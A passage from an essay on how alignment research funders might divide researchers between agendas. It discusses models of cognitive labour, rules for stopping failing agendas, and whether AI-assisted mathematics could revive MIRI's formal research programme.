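People who care only about credit have arrived at the best split. They might not if a method needed several people before it made progress. If one person working on B had only a 2% chance of success, nobody would switch to it first, even though two people would do well. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director can solve this by moving a whole group at once. This is an argument for large teams in alignment, where many agendas have only a few people, but it also means that a few directors decide which unpopular methods get a proper trial.

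### How far to trust the models

The example's gain of three percentage points disappears easily. If two people on method B had a 10% chance of success, the total chance would be 64%, and the field should have kept everyone on A. The gain also disappears if the methods tend to fail together. If B worked only when A did, the split would give a 60% chance of success. This matters in alignment because agendas that look different can share an assumption, such as that results on present models will carry over to more capable ones. Funding a second agenda that rests on the same assumption gives much less protection than the formula suggests.

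*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested two other assumptions, that scientists know what all their colleagues are working on and that they agree on each project's chances. Its simulation scattered 500 scientists over a surface where distance stood for difficulty of communication, and each chose between an easier and a harder project. When scientists could see what everyone was working on, they divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see only 12 units away, half the full distance, most chose the easier project. Below 7 units, all of them did, because scientists who can't see how many others are already on a project overestimate how much one more person will add to it.

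Disagreement about the projects' difficulty did less damage, putting between 1% and 7% of the scientists on the wrong project, and nearly 12% when the projects differed more. The errors usually favoured the easier project, but in a community of 50 they favoured the harder one.

Alignment researchers probably know better than most scientists who is working on what, since the field is small and Arb surveys it every year, but they are far from agreeing on each agenda's chances of success. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that such chances exist objectively, because phlogiston chemistry, for example, could never have worked however many people tried it. This objection seems less serious, since a funder who doesn't know which method works still has to choose what to fund.

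Other models have had similar problems. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, it helped to have scientists who deliberately looked for new approaches. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in the model and concluded that it gave no case for dividing labour. Other models suggested that scientists might do better by sharing fewer results, because early bad luck with a good method would then discourage fewer people. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that this benefit depends on the parameters and that cutting communication is a poor recommendation in general, so this work does not support MIRI's secrecy.

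Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that keep many approaches alive can also stop a community from agreeing on a successful theory when it has one. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* observes that all these models treat science as people solving a problem together. But alignment researchers often can't agree on what the problem is, and no model shows how a funder should divide ten people between two problems when it is unclear which one matters. Kitcher's argument is a good reason not to put everyone on the leading agenda, but it isn't a sound basis for working out how many people to put elsewhere.

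### Rules for stopping

A group can decide before it starts what result would make it stop, and by when. The physicists at Los Alamos had such a limit, and the Superalignment team set itself a deadline of four years. But a group has to choose the condition when it understands the problem least. In the example above, stopping after four years without results would end 32% of sound fast agendas and 81% of sound slow ones. To end only a tenth of the sound agendas of each kind, a funder would have to wait about eight years for fast ones and 45 for slow ones. Advance conditions therefore work best for single projects, such as Redwood's follow-up to its injury filter, which the team could have ended early without giving up on adversarial training as a whole.

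For a whole agenda, missing the date could lead to a review instead of an automatic end. Supporters will be tempted to explain the delay away, but they will at least have to say why their own written forecast was wrong.

Researchers can get an answer much sooner by using proxy tasks, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with sparse autoencoders. But an easily measured task may leave out what makes the real problem hard, as Redwood's did. Researchers can then fail for an irrelevant reason, or succeed and keep improving a score that no longer means much. It helps to write down beforehand what a failure would change.

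Outside reviewers have less to lose than the researchers do from judging an agenda honestly. But the people who best understand an unusual agenda tend to believe in it already, and everyone else judges it by the standards of their own field. A panel of leading AI researchers in 1970 would probably have ended research on neural networks. In the reviews of MIRI, specific objections were more useful than marks out of ten. A funder could therefore ask reviewers which step in the argument they expect to fail, and ask the researchers what evidence would show that the reviewers were right.

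Published post-mortems come too late to save the money, and their writers have reputations to protect. Readers may also turn a narrow failure into a general verdict, as they did with Minsky and Papert's theorems, and a group that admits failure may lose donors to groups that keep quiet. Even so, post-mortems take little effort, and a detailed one such as Redwood's helps people elsewhere, which the other rules mostly don't. Lakatos asked for little more than this when he said that people could stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted how it was doing. Funders could require a post-mortem for every grant, so that honest groups would no longer be at a disadvantage.

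### Does AI mathematics reopen the formal agendas?

AI systems can now do much of the work that made formal agendas slow. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools write rigorous proofs from only a high-level sketch. The forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes amateurs getting a proof of a career-defining theorem by asking a model for one, and senior mathematicians leaving for AI companies. One commenter recalled that MIRI used to present alignment as a mathematical problem, and suggested that somebody should now organise what remains of that problem for mathematicians.

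The stopping calculation shows why this could matter. After four years without a result, the slow agenda had a 26% chance of being sound. If AI raised a sound agenda's yearly chance of a result from 5% to 25%, the slow agenda's chance of a result in the next five years would rise from 6% to about 20%, even though nobody had learned anything new about whether it was sound. Five more years without a result would then lower the chance that it was sound to about 8%, so researchers would also find out much sooner if they were wasting their time. Faster AI may also bring the deadline closer, but if only two years were left, the chance of a result would still be about 11%.

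All this assumes that proofs were the bottleneck. The forum post *Agent foundations* says that work in that field is not really mathematics in the sense of deriving theorems from axioms. Several commenters under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought MIRI's old problems were either too hard to make progress on or too poorly defined. One gave the example of working out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Decision theorists want an object that behaves the right way, but none exists, so someone first has to decide by philosophical argument which properties it should have. Another commenter, who had left the subject a couple of years earlier, doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the parts that matter.

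There is little evidence from people who have tried using AI for agent foundations research. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works on theory with David Lorell wrote that language models were good at finding known facts and sometimes combined a few of them into a proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. Asked about newer models, including Claude Fable, the researcher replied that they were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well, and that the two were still testing them on the rest. Models have improved quickly at mathematics, so the earlier verdict shouldn't carry much weight now.

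AI can also supply problems. While one mathematician was writing a survey to attract colleagues to AI safety, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, which he has since released as a public collection. This removes the shortage of crisp problems that Yudkowsky complained of in 2013. But the collection doesn't show which of the new problems bear on safety, and when problems are so easy to generate, a long list of solved ones is less impressive. Open Philanthropy's reviewers could treat a theorem's difficulty as some sign of progress, but it is a much weaker sign when a model can prove the theorem overnight.

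The case for reopening is strongest for problems like logical uncertainty, where people mainly lack proofs, and weak for problems like identifying diamond. A funder could test the argument cheaply by giving current models the open questions that MIRI's researchers stated precisely, then asking people outside the field whether any of the answers would change how they build or check an AI.
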